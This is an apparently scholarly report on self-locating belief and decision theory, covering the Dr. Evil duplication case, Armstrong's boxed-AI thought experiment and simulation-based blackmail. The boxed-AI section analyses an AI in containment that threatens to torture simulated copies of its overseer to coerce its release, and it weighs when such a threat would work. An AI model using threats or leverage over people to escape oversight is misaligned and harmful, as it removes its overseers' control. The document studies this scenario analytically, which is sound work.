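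Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion, because he dislikes the idea that the Earth's survival could depend on which side makes more brains. But the race to make more brains doesn't require Dr. Evil to think he is exactly as likely to be the original as any particular copy. Suppose his memories entitled him to think he was a hundred times as likely to be the original. In the case with $100,000 at stake, the PDF would then need eleven more copies than he had, instead of one. The number of copies would be irrelevant only if he stayed, say, 95 per cent sure of being the original however many there were. He would then refuse in the original case, but he would still surrender if the torture were more than 19 times as bad as giving up his plans.

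### Problems with the general principle

A person can reject Indifference as a general principle and still think Dr. Evil should surrender. *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (Weatherson 2005) gives several objections to the principle, some of which have little to do with a single, exact duplicate.

In one of his cases, Dr. Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student called Dakota and puts the thousand Dakotas in numbered cells, whose colour changes gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. Nobody can distinguish neighbouring cells, so each Dakota should apparently think she is as likely to be in one cell as in the next. By repeating this step from cell to cell, she concludes that she is as likely to be in a red cell as in a green one, although she can see that her walls are green. The problem is that indistinguishability is not *transitive*, because A can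 look the same as B, and B the same as C, when A and C look different.

Weatherson thinks Elga has two good answers. Elga could deny that different colours are ever truly indistinguishable, or he could count two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. Neither answer would help Dr. Evil, since Dup's experiences match his exactly.

The principle also has a technical loophole. A centred world specifies everything, including, say, the exact half-life of a newly discovered element. If Dr. Evil doesn't know the half-life and spreads his confidence over a continuous range of values, he gives every individual centred world a probability of zero. These credences are all equal, so he can be certain that he is on the moon without violating the principle. Weatherson supplies a stronger version of the principle that removes the loophole by applying to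 less specific descriptions.

Infinitely many copies pose a more serious problem. In another case, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman, Morgan, and numbers the original 0 and the duplicates 1, 2, 3 and so on. If Morgan gives every number the same probability, each probability must be zero, so they add up to zero even though she is certain she has some number. This violates *countable additivity*, a standard rule under which the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities, even when the list is endless.

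Dr. Evil has also made the Morgans immortal. He wipes their memories every fifty years, and in invisible ink he writes each woman's serial number on her left leg and her number of wipes on her right. Suppose Morgan learned that her serial number was 57. Only 58 possible numbers of wipes (0 through 57) are not larger than that, and infinitely many are, so she would become certain that the number on her right leg was larger. But if she had learned the number of wipes first, she would have become certain that her serial number was larger.

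Some probability theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, reject countable additivity. Weatherson finds Indifference less plausible than the inferences Morgan would have to give up, though he doesn't claim to have a conclusive argument.

He also shows that the problem can arise when infinitely many copies are merely possible. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases Odysseus for now, makes two duplicates and rolls again to decide whether to torture both. He keeps doubling the group until he rolls a six. Odysseus knows that the next roll gives him a one-in-six chance of torture. But the group that Dr. Evil tortures always contains more than half of all the Odysseuses, so by Indifference he should think his chance of torture is more than a half. The two calculations disagree even though there is zero chance that Dr. Evil never rolls a six and so makes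 infinitely many copies.

These cases are good reasons to doubt that Indifference always holds. But they don't give Dr. Evil a better estimate than one half for the probability that he is the duplicate, and a principle that covered only a known, finite number of copies would still lead him to surrender.

### Why exactly a half?

Weatherson's main theoretical objection does apply to Dr. Evil. Following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, he distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Someone predicting in 1937 what copper would cost twenty years later faced uncertainty, because he had no good reason to give any particular price a precise probability. Weatherson thinks Indifference treats uncertainty about who one is as if it were risk. He would allow a range of probabilities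 instead. For example, Dr. Evil's probability of being the original might range from 0.2 to 0.8. His probability of being Dup would then have the same range, so he would treat the two possibilities alike without giving either a probability of exactly 0.5.

Weatherson answers Coma the same way. Suppose a gambler called Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back, and Jane, who knows nothing about horses, hears him celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. Her probability for a two was one in six before she heard him, but now it should be as vague as her opinion about whether horse two won. In Coma, Al learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his confidence in heads should become as vague as his confidence that he is Al.

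Dr. Evil may still have to surrender even if his probability of being Dup is vague. If it ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, he expects to lose at most $80,000 by surrendering and at least $200,000 by refusing. Refusing is better only at probabilities below one in eleven. Even if his range went from 0 to 1, he would surrender if he judged each option by its worst expected loss, which is $100,000 for surrendering and $1,000,000 for refusing. He could refuse only under a more permissive rule, such as one that allows any act that is best at some probability in the range.

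Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, think Elga's argument is circular. They deny that Al has the same evidence about the toss when he wakes in Coma as he had the night before. He no longer knows that he is Al, and he has learned that who he is depends on how the coin landed. If he thinks he is probably Al, he should also become more confident in heads.

Suppose that after an ordinary duplication Al would be 90 per cent confident of being Al. The coin has a 10 per cent chance of heads, so "heads and Al" gets 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, and "tails and duplicate" gets 0.9 × 0.1, also 9 per cent. What he learns on waking in Coma rules out the other two combinations, so he should then be 50 per cent confident in heads. His confidence in heads stays at 10 per cent only if he started out equally confident of being Al and of being the duplicate, which is the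 equality Elga set out to prove.

Elga replied by email that his claim about the mixed clue could be a premise that is appealing in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agree that the argument would then not be circular, but they don't find the premise independently appealing. They are right that Coma won't persuade anyone who already favours being Al. But it does make a drawback of that view clearer, because a man who is 99 per cent confident of being Al has to wake in Coma about 92 per cent confident that the coin landed heads, although he knows that heads had only a 10 per cent chance.

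Azhar and colleagues still consider equal credence "a very reasonable principle" when nothing favours either possibility, and they plan to use it in cosmology. They also agree that Dr. Evil ought to surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plan. Their criticism means only that he could consistently be more than ten-elevenths confident that he is on the moon, and therefore refuse.

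### Ways to stay sure

A few critics think Dr. Evil may stay sure of who he is. In a 2004 post called *Indifference*, Schwarz finds Elga's restriction to one possible world arbitrary. He sees no more reason to care whether two possible people live in the same world than whether they live in the same city. He also thinks the restricted principle still leads to scepticism, because a sceptic with enough skill and money could win any argument by building a brain in a vat with his opponent's experiences.

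Schwarz prefers a principle under which two possibilities get equal credence if they fit a person's evidence and earlier beliefs equally well. O'Leary always expected to be awake at both 1:00 and 2:00, so his earlier beliefs don't favour either. But Dr. Evil never expected to find himself in a laboratory on Earth, so Schwarz concludes that he "should be unimpressed" unless he was already a sceptic. Dup has the same earlier beliefs, so he will be unimpressed too, and the PDF will torture him.

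Dr. Evil could also appeal to the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view, which Weatherson mentions, that a person's evidence depends on what he knows, not just on how things seem to him. The real Dr. Evil may know that he is on the moon, in which case his evidence rules out his being Dup. Weatherson doesn't think this refutes Elga, who would reject Williamson's view from the start. The argument is also little practical help to the man who gets the message, because Dup would claim the same knowledge and couldn't tell that he lacked it.

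Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that the reader of the message can rationally divide his confidence between being Dr. Evil and being Dup in any way that obeys the rules of probability. This gives him more freedom than either of these views. When somebody wakes without a clock and wonders what time it is, her estimate can reflect what she knows about the biological processes that determined when she woke. But no process put the reader of the message into Dr. Evil's body or Dup's, so once he knows that both men exist and what each is doing, there are no further physical facts for his confidence to reflect.

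Adlam expects people to object that bad credences lose bets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, defended particular credences for prisoners in a dungeon by pointing out that 90 per cent of those who bet accordingly would win. Adlam argues that self-locating credences in such cases just encode the bettor's goals, so Bostrom's prisoners should follow his advice if they want as many of them as possible to win.

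The two men who received the PDF's message together lose $100,000 if both surrender and $1,000,000 if both refuse, so someone who wanted to keep their combined losses low would surrender. Someone who cared only about the man on the moon would refuse, as Dr. Evil wanted to do before the duplication. If Adlam is right, a man reading the message can choose either goal without making a mistake about who he is. He may find it hard to treat this as a matter of preference when he could be tortured in ten minutes.

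## The boxed AI that threatens simulated copies

In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI and decision theory, posted a thought experiment on LessWrong in which the threatener needs only a computer. The Philosophy Defense Force had to build a body and a battlestation for the duplicate it threatened.

A man called Dave is talking to an artificial intelligence that its makers keep in a "box", a computer whose only link to the outside world is a text terminal. Dave can let it out, but so far he has refused. As he gets up to leave, the AI makes a threat in three steps:

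- If Dave doesn't let it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years.
- It will start the copies in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and replicate everything he has experienced since. It will torture them only if they also decide not to let it out.
- It asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

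In the first step, the AI threatens only other people, and Dave may not care about them. The second step means the copies will have this same conversation, so by the third Dave has to consider that he may be a copy himself. One commenter objected that the AI is still waiting for Dave's answer, so it can't have made any copies yet and Dave must be real. But every copy will relive the same wait and could make the same argument.

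Suppose there are *N* copies and one original. If Dave divides his confidence equally among them, as Elga recommended for Dr. Evil, his probability of being simulated is *N* / (*N* + 1). That is one half for a single copy and 99.9999 per cent for a million.

### What Dave cares about

Suppose Dave believes that a million copies are already running, which another commenter suggested the AI should claim. Letting the AI out would be as bad for the real Dave as losing $10,000,000 (*c*), perhaps because it would kill him. A thousand years of torture would be as bad as losing $1,000,000,000 (*H*). A copy, like Dup, loses nothing by giving in. If Dave cares only about himself, his expected losses are:

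- release: *c* / (*N* + 1), or about $10
- refuse: *N* × *H* / (*N* + 1), or about $1 billion

He should release the AI whenever *N* × *H* is greater than *c*, so with these values a single copy would be enough to justify release. Causal and evidential decision theory give the same answer here, as they did in the Dr. Evil case.

In Newcomb's problem, a simulated agent's choice only determines how much money the real participant gets. Neal therefore considers an agent who, if she were the simulation, would not care about the real participant and so would have no stake in the choice. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson justifies taking one box by imagining the agent and her simulation as "tethered together" with common interests. The boxed AI's threat doesn't require common interests. Neither the copy nor the original knows which he is,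 but even if both are selfish, the copy wants to avoid torture and the original wants to keep the AI in its box.

In Armstrong's own wording, the AI makes the copies only if the real Dave refuses. This makes the problem harder for a causal decision theorist, because either decision gives him a reason to change his mind. If Dave is sure that he will release the AI, he can infer that the real Dave does so too and that no copies ever exist. He must then be the real Dave, and he would rather refuse. If he is sure that he will refuse, he is almost certainly a copy and would rather release the AI.

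An evidential decision theorist avoids this instability. If he releases the AI, he is real and loses $10 million, and if he refuses, he almost certainly faces torture, so he releases it. But if he thought release was worse than the torture, no number of copies would change his mind under this wording of the threat. Enough copies would change his mind if they were already running.

Now suppose Dave cares equally about everybody, including the copies and the people outside. Let *R* be the total harm of release. If the AI would kill eight billion people, and each death is as bad as losing $10 million, *R* is $80 quadrillion. An evidential decision theorist expects every Dave to make the same choice, so he compares *R* with *N* × *H*, the harm of torturing all the copies. With a million copies, *N* × *H* is $1 quadrillion, which is less than *R*, so he refuses.

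A causal decision theorist can't choose for the other Daves. If he is the original, releasing the AI causes all of *R*, and if he is a copy, refusing causes one man's torture. His expected losses are *R* / (*N* + 1) for releasing and *N* × *H* / (*N* + 1) for refusing. The denominators are the same, so he also compares *R* with *N* × *H* and reaches the same break-even point of 80 million copies.

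| What Dave cares about | Copies already running | Expected loss from releasing | Expected loss from refusing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only himself | 1 million | about $10 | about $1 billion | Release |
| Everybody equally | 1 million | about $80 billion | about $1 billion | Refuse |
| Everybody equally | 100 million | about $800 million | about $1 billion | Release |
| Only people outside | any number | more than $0 | $0 | Refuse |

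These are the causal decision theorist's figures. The last row describes someone who doesn't mind what happens to copies, even if he is one. He can ignore the threat, because his choice affects the outside world only if he is real.

The AI would probably have to threaten more than 80 million copies to make release the better choice for someone who cares about everybody. Several commenters pointed out that an AI willing to torture people inside its box may also torture people once it is out, when it will have far more computing power, and that harm should be counted in *R*. Another commenter argued that the copies deserve a vote. If Dave would accept torture to save humanity, so would each of them, and the AI would be torturing millions of volunteers. This matters to someone who thinks consent can justify a sacrifice, but it doesn't reduce the total suffering.

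### If the copies may not exist

Dave may doubt that the AI has made any copies. How much this doubt protects him depends on which side is right in a dispute about self-locating belief. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the dispute with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent. "Halfers" give each result of the toss a probability of one half and divide it evenly among the agents who would exist after that result, so the agent's probability of being the simulation is one quarter. "Thirders" give more weight to a result that produces more agents. They treat the three possible agents (the real one after either result, and the simulation) as equally likely, so the probability is one third.

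The halfer and thirder views give similar answers when there is one simulation, but their answers can differ widely when there are a million. Let *s* be the probability, judged without regard to how many people are in Dave's position, that the AI is running its *N* copies. A halfer's probability of being simulated is *s* × *N* / (*N* + 1), and a thirder's is *s* × *N* / (1 + *s* × *N*).

| Probability that the copies exist | Halfer's probability of being simulated | Thirder's probability of being simulated |
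|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50% | 99.9998% |
| 1% | about 1% | 99.99% |
| One in a million | about one in a million | 50% |

With the earlier sums, a selfish halfer gives in if *s* is above about 1 per cent, and a selfish thirder gives in if it is above about one in 100 million. A thirder would therefore refuse only if almost certain that the AI was lying.

The AI can also raise *N* just by claiming a larger number. Some commenters compared this to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes a promise or threat so large that even a tiny chance of its being true seems to justify paying him. A thirder can resist if he thinks larger claims are less likely to be true. If he thinks the claim of a million copies has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, he should refuse. But to keep refusing as the claimed number rises, he has to lower his probability at least as fast.

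### Whether the AI could do it

Many of the people who replied to Armstrong doubted that the AI could copy Dave at all. It knows him only through a text terminal, and what he has typed can't contain his whole memory. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, an earlier paper by Neal, a predictor has to measure the relevant aspects of a participant's brain very accurately, and the boxed AI has no means of measuring Dave's.

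One reply was that the simulated people needn't match the real Dave. The AI could invent a person with a childhood, a job and a memory of walking up to the terminal, and that person couldn't compare himself with the real Dave. So Dave can't rule out being a simulation just because nobody scanned his brain. But Elga's principle no longer implies that he should divide his confidence equally, because a million invented people with different pasts aren't copies of him, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of them had exactly his memories.

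*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a paper about AI agents, suggests asking which agents someone could simulate so well that the agents couldn't tell the simulation from reality, rather than whether such simulations are possible in general. Developers routinely test and simulate AI agents that can't tell the tests from real use. If Dave were a program whose code the boxed AI had read, most of the doubts about brain scans would disappear.

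The AI would also have to work quickly if Dave can switch it off. Suppose he takes ten seconds to reach the switch. To finish a thousand years of torture by then, the AI would have to run each copy about three billion times faster than real time. Running a million copies that fast would take as much computing power as running about three quadrillion at normal speed. A computer that fits in a locked room seems unlikely to have that much.

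Dave may take some comfort from the switch even if he is a copy and his own switch isn't connected to anything. An evidential or functional decision theorist expects the real Dave to act as he does, so if he presses his switch, the real Dave probably presses the working one and ends the simulation early. One commenter said he would rather have several million copies of himself die this way than suffer for a thousand years each. A causal decision theorist who thinks he is a copy takes comfort only if he already expects the real Dave to press the switch, since pressing his own doesn't affect what the real Dave does.

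### Whether it would, and whether it could prove it

Once Dave has refused, torturing the copies gains the AI nothing and uses computing power that it could put into its next escape attempt. Several commenters therefore expected it to be bluffing. The AI would also struggle to prove that it wasn't. Dave can't inspect a million minds, and the cleverer the AI is, the more likely a convincing proof is to contain a flaw he can't find.

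Armstrong later added a line asking readers to consider an AI that they know, from its design, to be trustworthy. This rules out a bluff, but a strictly honest AI would have trouble making the threat. It has to tell each copy of Dave that it will make several million more copies if he refuses. When a copy refuses, the AI tortures him and makes no more, so what it told him was false. (If it did make them, each of those would need several million copies too, and so on without end.) Someone who knows that the AI never lies to anyone, real or simulated, can therefore conclude that he is real. The AI could avoid the problem by telling every listener, in the style of the PDF, that one Dave is outside the box and several million are inside it, which can be true whoever reads it.

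### A listener known to refuse

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong's post that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, so he will never be in one. An AI that could simulate him would know that the threat would only get it switched off.

Wei Dai replied that the AI could claim to have simulated the listener already and either tortured the copies or spared them depending on what it found. The real listener could then prevent nothing by resetting the AI, however quickly he reached the button. For someone who cares about copies but is sure he is real, the threat now has the same structure as the town's torture schedule, so a causal decision theorist again refuses and an evidential decision theorist gives in. But Yudkowsky explained that he was relying on the AI to foresee his refusal, not on his speed.

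The same reasoning leads a functional decision theorist to refuse the blackmailer's letter, and it can apply even to someone who would otherwise give in. Suppose Dave cares about everybody and there would be 100 million copies, enough to make releasing the AI the better choice once he hears the threat. The AI threatens only people it expects to give in, and its predictions are right a fraction *a* of the time. A policy of releasing then has an expected loss of *a* × *R*, and a policy of refusing has an expected loss of (1 − *a*) × *N* × *H*. Refusing is the better policy if the AI is right more than about 56 per cent of the time. With a billion copies, the threshold rises to about 93 per cent.

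If Dave has always been firmly disposed to refuse and hears the threat anyway, the AI may be unable to predict him. In that case its copies of him are probably poor, and he has less reason to think he is one. But the AI may also not mind a refusal, or it may still be running a simulation to find out what he would do.

Another commenter pointed out that the AI could simulate many people who are much like Yudkowsky but wouldn't press the button. Yudkowsky would have little reason to think he was one of them, since he would press it. But he might still care about them, and his habit of refusing wouldn't protect them. A listener who doesn't know whether he would press the button is in a worse position, because he can't rule out being one of the simulated people until he has decided.

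Yudkowsky thought the right rule was obviously to ignore blackmail but respond to offers that benefit both sides, though he said he wasn't sure how to derive it. A popular retelling, VICE's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, shows why the rule is hard to apply. In it, the AI has made a trillion simulated people and promises endless euphoria to those who open its box and endless torment to those who don't. The article suggests that rigorously ignoring some kinds of blackmail may be the only defence. But a trillion blissful lives are also a very large offer to someone who cares about everybody, and a policy of ignoring blackmail doesn't settle whether to accept it.

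Some commenters tried to separate threats from offers by the AI's motive. If the AI began torturing simulated people because it enjoyed doing so, its proposal to stop in return for something could be a genuine trade, but if it began so that it could demand something for stopping, Dave should refuse. One reply noted that an AI might long ago have made itself enjoy torture to make its blackmail more effective.

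### Promising to reward refusers

One commenter suggested that Dave make a counter-promise. Once he has built his own superintelligent AI, he will have it colonise space and use a good part of a galaxy's resources to simulate people in exactly his present situation. Those who refuse to release the boxed AI will get a surprise party and then a blissful life. If Dave expects to keep this promise, he is far more likely to be one of these simulated people, who are rewarded for refusing, than one of the relatively few that the boxed AI can simulate.

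Dr. Evil's brains in vats faced torture if they surrendered, whereas these "defensive simulations" offer a reward for refusing. Let *M* be the number of them and *G* the value of the reward to each. Dave's expected losses, if he cares only about himself, are:

- release: *c* / (1 + *N* + *M*)
- refuse: (*N* × *H* − *M* × *G*) / (1 + *N* + *M*)

Refusing is better when *M* × *G* is greater than *N* × *H* − *c*. If he values the blissful life at $100 million, and the torture is ten times as bad as that life is good, he needs about ten million defensive simulations to offset a million threatened copies. The commenter accepted that the plan wouldn't work for someone who thinks no amount of bliss can make up for extreme suffering.

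The plan also requires Dave to keep his word when he no longer has a selfish reason to do so. If he refuses, switches off the boxed AI and grows old outside, he will know that he was the real Dave, and he would gain nothing by giving up part of a galaxy to throw parties for simulated people. A causal decision theorist would have to bind himself in advance, and he may not have time while the AI waits for an answer. Another commenter pointed out that the plan needs somebody to release a superintelligent AI, which is what Dave is trying to avoid. A threatener with more computing power could also always add copies, as in Elga's brain race.

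A less demanding proposal was to save the boxed AI's memory before switching it off. In a few years, with better computers, Dave could recover his copies from it and give them good lives to make up for what they had suffered. This wouldn't prevent their torture, and it would only be possible if the AI hadn't already erased them.

### Torture whatever the copies choose

Another commenter proposed a version in which the AI threatens to create several million thinking beings if the person outside refuses to release it. These beings don't have to be copies of Dave and may be nothing like him. The AI will have a conversation like this one with each of them, then torture them all whatever they answer.

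A selfish causal decision theorist refuses. If he is simulated, nothing he says can save him, and if he is real, releasing the AI costs him $10 million. Like the town's resident, he does better by refusing in either case.

The commenter thought that an evidential decision theorist would give in. If Dave refuses, he knows that the person outside refused, since either Dave is that person or he exists only because that person refused. He is then almost certainly one of the millions awaiting torture. If he agrees to release the AI, the person outside may have agreed too, and then no simulated beings exist and Dave is safe. Agreeing is therefore good news, just as paying is for the homeowner in XOR blackmail.

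This works if the simulated beings are exact copies of Dave, because he can then expect the person outside to answer as he does. If they are strangers, whether it works depends on whether he is a halfer or a thirder. Suppose there would be a million of them, and that everyone, including the person outside, independently has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing. A halfer who agrees has a two-thirds chance of being the person outside, while one who refuses has a chance of only about one in 500,000. A selfish evidential decision theorist who is a halfer therefore releases the AI. For a thirder, the chance is about one in 500,000 whichever answer he gives. Agreeing gives him no evidence about whether he is the person outside, so he refuses in order to avoid the small chance of losing $10 million.

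A functional decision theorist also refuses if the others are strangers who reason in their own ways, because the output of his decision procedure doesn't determine what the person outside will do.

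## A predictor who simulates the agent before deciding whether to threaten

The boxed AI copies Dave in order to hurt the copies, but a blackmailer might copy his victim only to find out what she would do. In mechanical blackmail, he writes only to people he predicts will pay, and so far it hasn't mattered how he predicts this. Suppose he shows his letter to a simulation of the victim, deletes the simulation once it has answered, and sends the real letter only if the simulation paid. The woman reading the letter then has to consider that she may be the simulation. If she is, he hasn't sent a real letter yet, and her answer determines whether he will.

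The possibility of being the simulation matters most to a causal decision theorist. She pays in mechanical blackmail because, once she has opened the letter, nothing she does can change whether the blackmailer sent it. If she may be the simulation, refusing might still prevent the threat. Several people have used the same reasoning to argue that causal decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

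### A causal argument for taking one box

Aaronson gave an early version of the argument in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). He wanted to take the million in Newcomb's problem while still believing that the future doesn't affect the past. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. Someone choosing between the boxes can let her choice depend on anything in her head. In Aaronson's example, a person remembers a summer camp, a patronising counsellor and some forbidden candy bars, counts the letters in their names, gets an odd number and therefore takes one box. A predictor who foresaw that choice must have foreseen the memories too. Aaronson concludes that the predictor is running a copy of the person, and that neither the copy nor the original can tell which it is.

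A reader objected that the predictor only has to forecast one choice, not a whole mind. Aaronson answered that since the choice could depend on any memory, forecasting it is as hard as forecasting everything else. That is true of someone who chooses by counting letters, but most people don't choose that way. The same reader added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could check who had heard of it and accepted it. Neal thinks that only nearly perfect prediction requires a simulation, and points out that some people's choices will depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil lead breaks.

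Suppose the predictor does run one simulation, and fills box B if and only if the simulation takes one box. The agent thinks she is as likely to be the simulation as the real participant, and either way she wants the real participant to end up with as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. If she is real, it costs her the $1,000 in box A. The advantage of taking one box is therefore

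0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

One-boxing is better even if she is almost sure she isn't the simulation, as long as her probability of being it is above about 0.1 per cent.

An evidential decision theorist in the same position also takes one box, but for her the advantage is nearly $999,000 if the simulation is nearly perfect. Neal explains that this is twice the causal theorist's advantage because the causal calculation covers the effect of only one person's choice, and two people are choosing, the real participant and the simulated one. If both take one box, the real participant gains twice $499,500.

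This reasoning doesn't require influence backwards in time, since the simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box. A functional decision theorist treats her decision as settling both the prediction and the real choice, while the causal decision theorist here thinks she affects only one of them and doesn't know which.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on LessWrong, applies the argument to a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tells someone that a fair coin has landed against her and asks her for $100. If it had landed the other way, he would have given her $1,000,000, provided he predicted that she would pay when asked. A causal decision theorist normally keeps her $100. But if the predictor runs a simulation only when the coin lands in her favour, the person he is asking may be that simulation. If she thinks the odds of this are even, paying is worth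 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $499,950. So she pays, which is what she would have wanted to commit to before the toss.

### Showing the letter to the simulation

A threat is less straightforward because the simulation argument can support either giving in or refusing. The following worked example is original to this report, but a theorem discussed below provides a way to check it.

The blackmailer demands $1,000 (*c*) and threatens a loss of $1,000,000 (*H*). He runs one perfect simulation of the woman. If it pays, he sends the real letter, and if it refuses, he leaves her alone. Both the woman and her simulation care only about what the real woman loses. Each causal decision theorist who reads the letter takes the other's response as given, because she can't affect it, except that the simulation's response determines whether the real woman gets a letter at all. The real woman's losses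 are:

| | Reader is the simulation, real woman would pay | Reader is real, simulation has paid | Reader is the simulation, real woman would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader pays | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Reader refuses | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Suppose first that she expects to pay, and so expects her counterpart to pay as well. The simulation and the real woman will both read the letter, so she gives each possibility a probability of one half. Her expected losses are:

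- pay: 0.5 × *c* + 0.5 × *c* = *c*, or $1,000
- refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × *H* = *H* / 2, or $500,000

Paying is better whenever *H* is more than twice *c*. Having expected to pay, she finds that she should.

Now suppose she is someone who refuses. The simulation refuses too, so the blackmailer never writes to the real woman, and anyone reading the letter must be the simulation. If the simulation paid, he would send the real letter, and the real woman would refuse and lose $1,000,000. If the simulation refuses, the real woman loses nothing, so the woman reading the letter should refuse, as she expected to.

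Each policy is therefore stable, meaning that a causal decision theorist who is sure she will follow it has no reason to change her mind. The two differ by only $1,000 for the real woman, but that difference is what makes blackmail profitable. If the blackmailer had threatened a loss of less than twice what he was asking for, only refusing would be stable. With a threatened loss of $1,500, for example, she would expect to lose $750 by refusing and $1,000 by paying.

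An evidential decision theorist doesn't have this problem, provided she also cares about the real woman. If she refuses, her counterpart refuses too, so she must be the simulation and the real woman loses nothing. If she pays, the real woman loses $1,000. So she refuses, although she pays in ordinary mechanical blackmail, where she is sure the letter is real. The functional decision theorist refuses in both cases.

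What if the woman doesn't know what she will do? Let *p* be the probability that she pays on reading the letter, and suppose the simulation and the real woman each decide independently with that probability. The blackmailer writes with probability *p*, and the real woman then pays with probability *p* or refuses with probability 1 − *p*. Judged in advance, her expected loss is

*p* × (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *H*).

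| Probability of paying | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0 |
| 1% | about $9,900 |
| 50.05% | about $250,250 |
| 99% | about $10,900 |
| 100% | $1,000 |

Someone who always pays does worse by occasionally refusing, and someone who always refuses does far worse by occasionally paying. The tipping point is a probability of paying of *H* / (2 × (*H* − *c*)), which is 50.05 per cent here. If the agent thinks she is more likely than that to pay, causal reasoning pushes her towards paying, and if she thinks she is less likely, it pushes her towards refusing. A causal decision theorist could end up paying simply because she initially thought she probably would.

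Running more simulations helps the blackmailer. Neal considers a Newcomb predictor who runs three and goes by the majority. A single simulation that takes both boxes is outvoted if the other two take one, so the agent can occasionally take both with little risk. Her best policy is to take one box 99.98 per cent of the time, which gains her eight cents on average over always taking one. That gain is trivial, but the same voting rule matters more for a threat. Suppose the blackmailer writes if at least two of three simulations pay. A simulated woman who expects the others to pay can't stop the letter by refusing alone. Only the one-in-four chance that she is real matters, so paying is stable whenever *H* is greater than *c*, not just when it is more than double *c*. If she instead expects the others to refuse, paying alone won't cause the letter, so her only reason to refuse is that one of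 the others might pay by mistake.

### What causal decision theory permits

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist with suitable beliefs about who she might be can always justify the ex ante optimal policy. They count a policy as permitted if it is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. Refusing the blackmailer's demand and paying it are both ratifiable.

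The answer depends on how she divides her confidence among the people she might be. The right response to the boxed AI's threat depended on whether halfers or thirders are correct. Their names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, halfers put the probability of heads at one half and thirders put it at one third. Cooper and colleagues use *generalised thirding*, an extension of the thirder's view. To find the probability that she is in a particular situation, the agent divides the number of times she should expect to be in it by the number of times she should expect to be choosing at all.

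In the blackmail example, the simulation always reads the letter and the real woman reads it with probability *p*. When she reads it, her probability of being real is therefore *p* / (1 + *p*), which is one half if she always pays and zero if she always refuses. Halfers give the same answers in those two cases, so the dispute doesn't affect whether either policy is stable.

In other problems, the choice between halfing and thirding does matter. One example is the Newcomb predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time because he tosses a coin to choose between simulating the agent and deciding at random whether to fill box B. With $1,000 in box A, halfers and thirders both take one box. If box A holds $400,000 instead, one-boxing is still the better policy, averaging $750,000 against $650,000. The thirder still takes one box, because a one-third chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 is worth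 more than a two-thirds chance of losing $400,000. The halfer puts these chances at a quarter and three quarters, and so takes both boxes. Thirding gives the simulation just enough weight for the agent's choice to match the policy that is best in advance.

This is an instance of a general result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. If things depend on the agent's choice only through exact copies of her, causal decision theory with generalised thirding always permits the ex ante optimal policies. A later version of the theorem, which Cooper and colleagues restate, shows that the theory permits exactly the policies that no slight shift in the agent's probabilities towards any act would improve, judged in advance. Optimal policies meet this condition because nothing improves on them.

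The blackmail example passes the check. A slight shift away from always refusing increases the expected loss and, if *H* is more than 2*c*, so does a slight shift away from always paying. But the theorem also permits paying 50.05 per cent of the time, where a tiny shift either way makes almost no difference. That is not a reason to adopt this policy, since the table shows it is the worst one the woman could have.

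Cooper and colleagues give a similar example, in which two selfish twins, Dorothea and Theodora, have robbed a bank and can each cooperate or defect. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea believes that her sister's choices depend on hers as though Theodora ran three simulations of her on each occasion and followed the majority five times in six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she is one-seventh confident of being real. Causal decision theory then permits her to always defect, or to cooperate about 36 or about 88 per cent of the time. Judged in advance, the 88 per cent policy is the best of all possible policies and the 36 per cent policy is the worst.

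So the theorem guarantees that a causal decision theorist may follow the best policy, but not that she will. The other policies she may follow can even include refusing when she ought to pay. Suppose that one time in a hundred the blackmailer sends the letter without running a simulation. A policy of refusing now loses $10,000 on average, and a policy of paying loses $1,000. But a woman who expects to refuse is 99 per cent sure that she is the simulation. She thinks that paying would probably cause the blackmailer to send a real letter, and that the real woman would then refuse to pay and lose $1,000,000. Her expected loss is $10,000 if she refuses and about $990,000 if she pays, so she refuses, and her policy is stable even though it loses ten times as much as a policy of paying.

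### Predictions that aren't simulations

A predictor's choices might depend on the agent's even if the predictor doesn't simulate her. Cooper and colleagues describe this dependence with a function that takes the agent's probabilities of choosing each act and returns the predictor's probabilities. If the function is a suitable polynomial, they can replace the predictor with one who runs a fixed number of simulations and responds to the simulated choices. If the function is only continuous, they can approximate it as closely as they like by adding simulations, and some of the policies permitted in these approximations approach an optimal policy.

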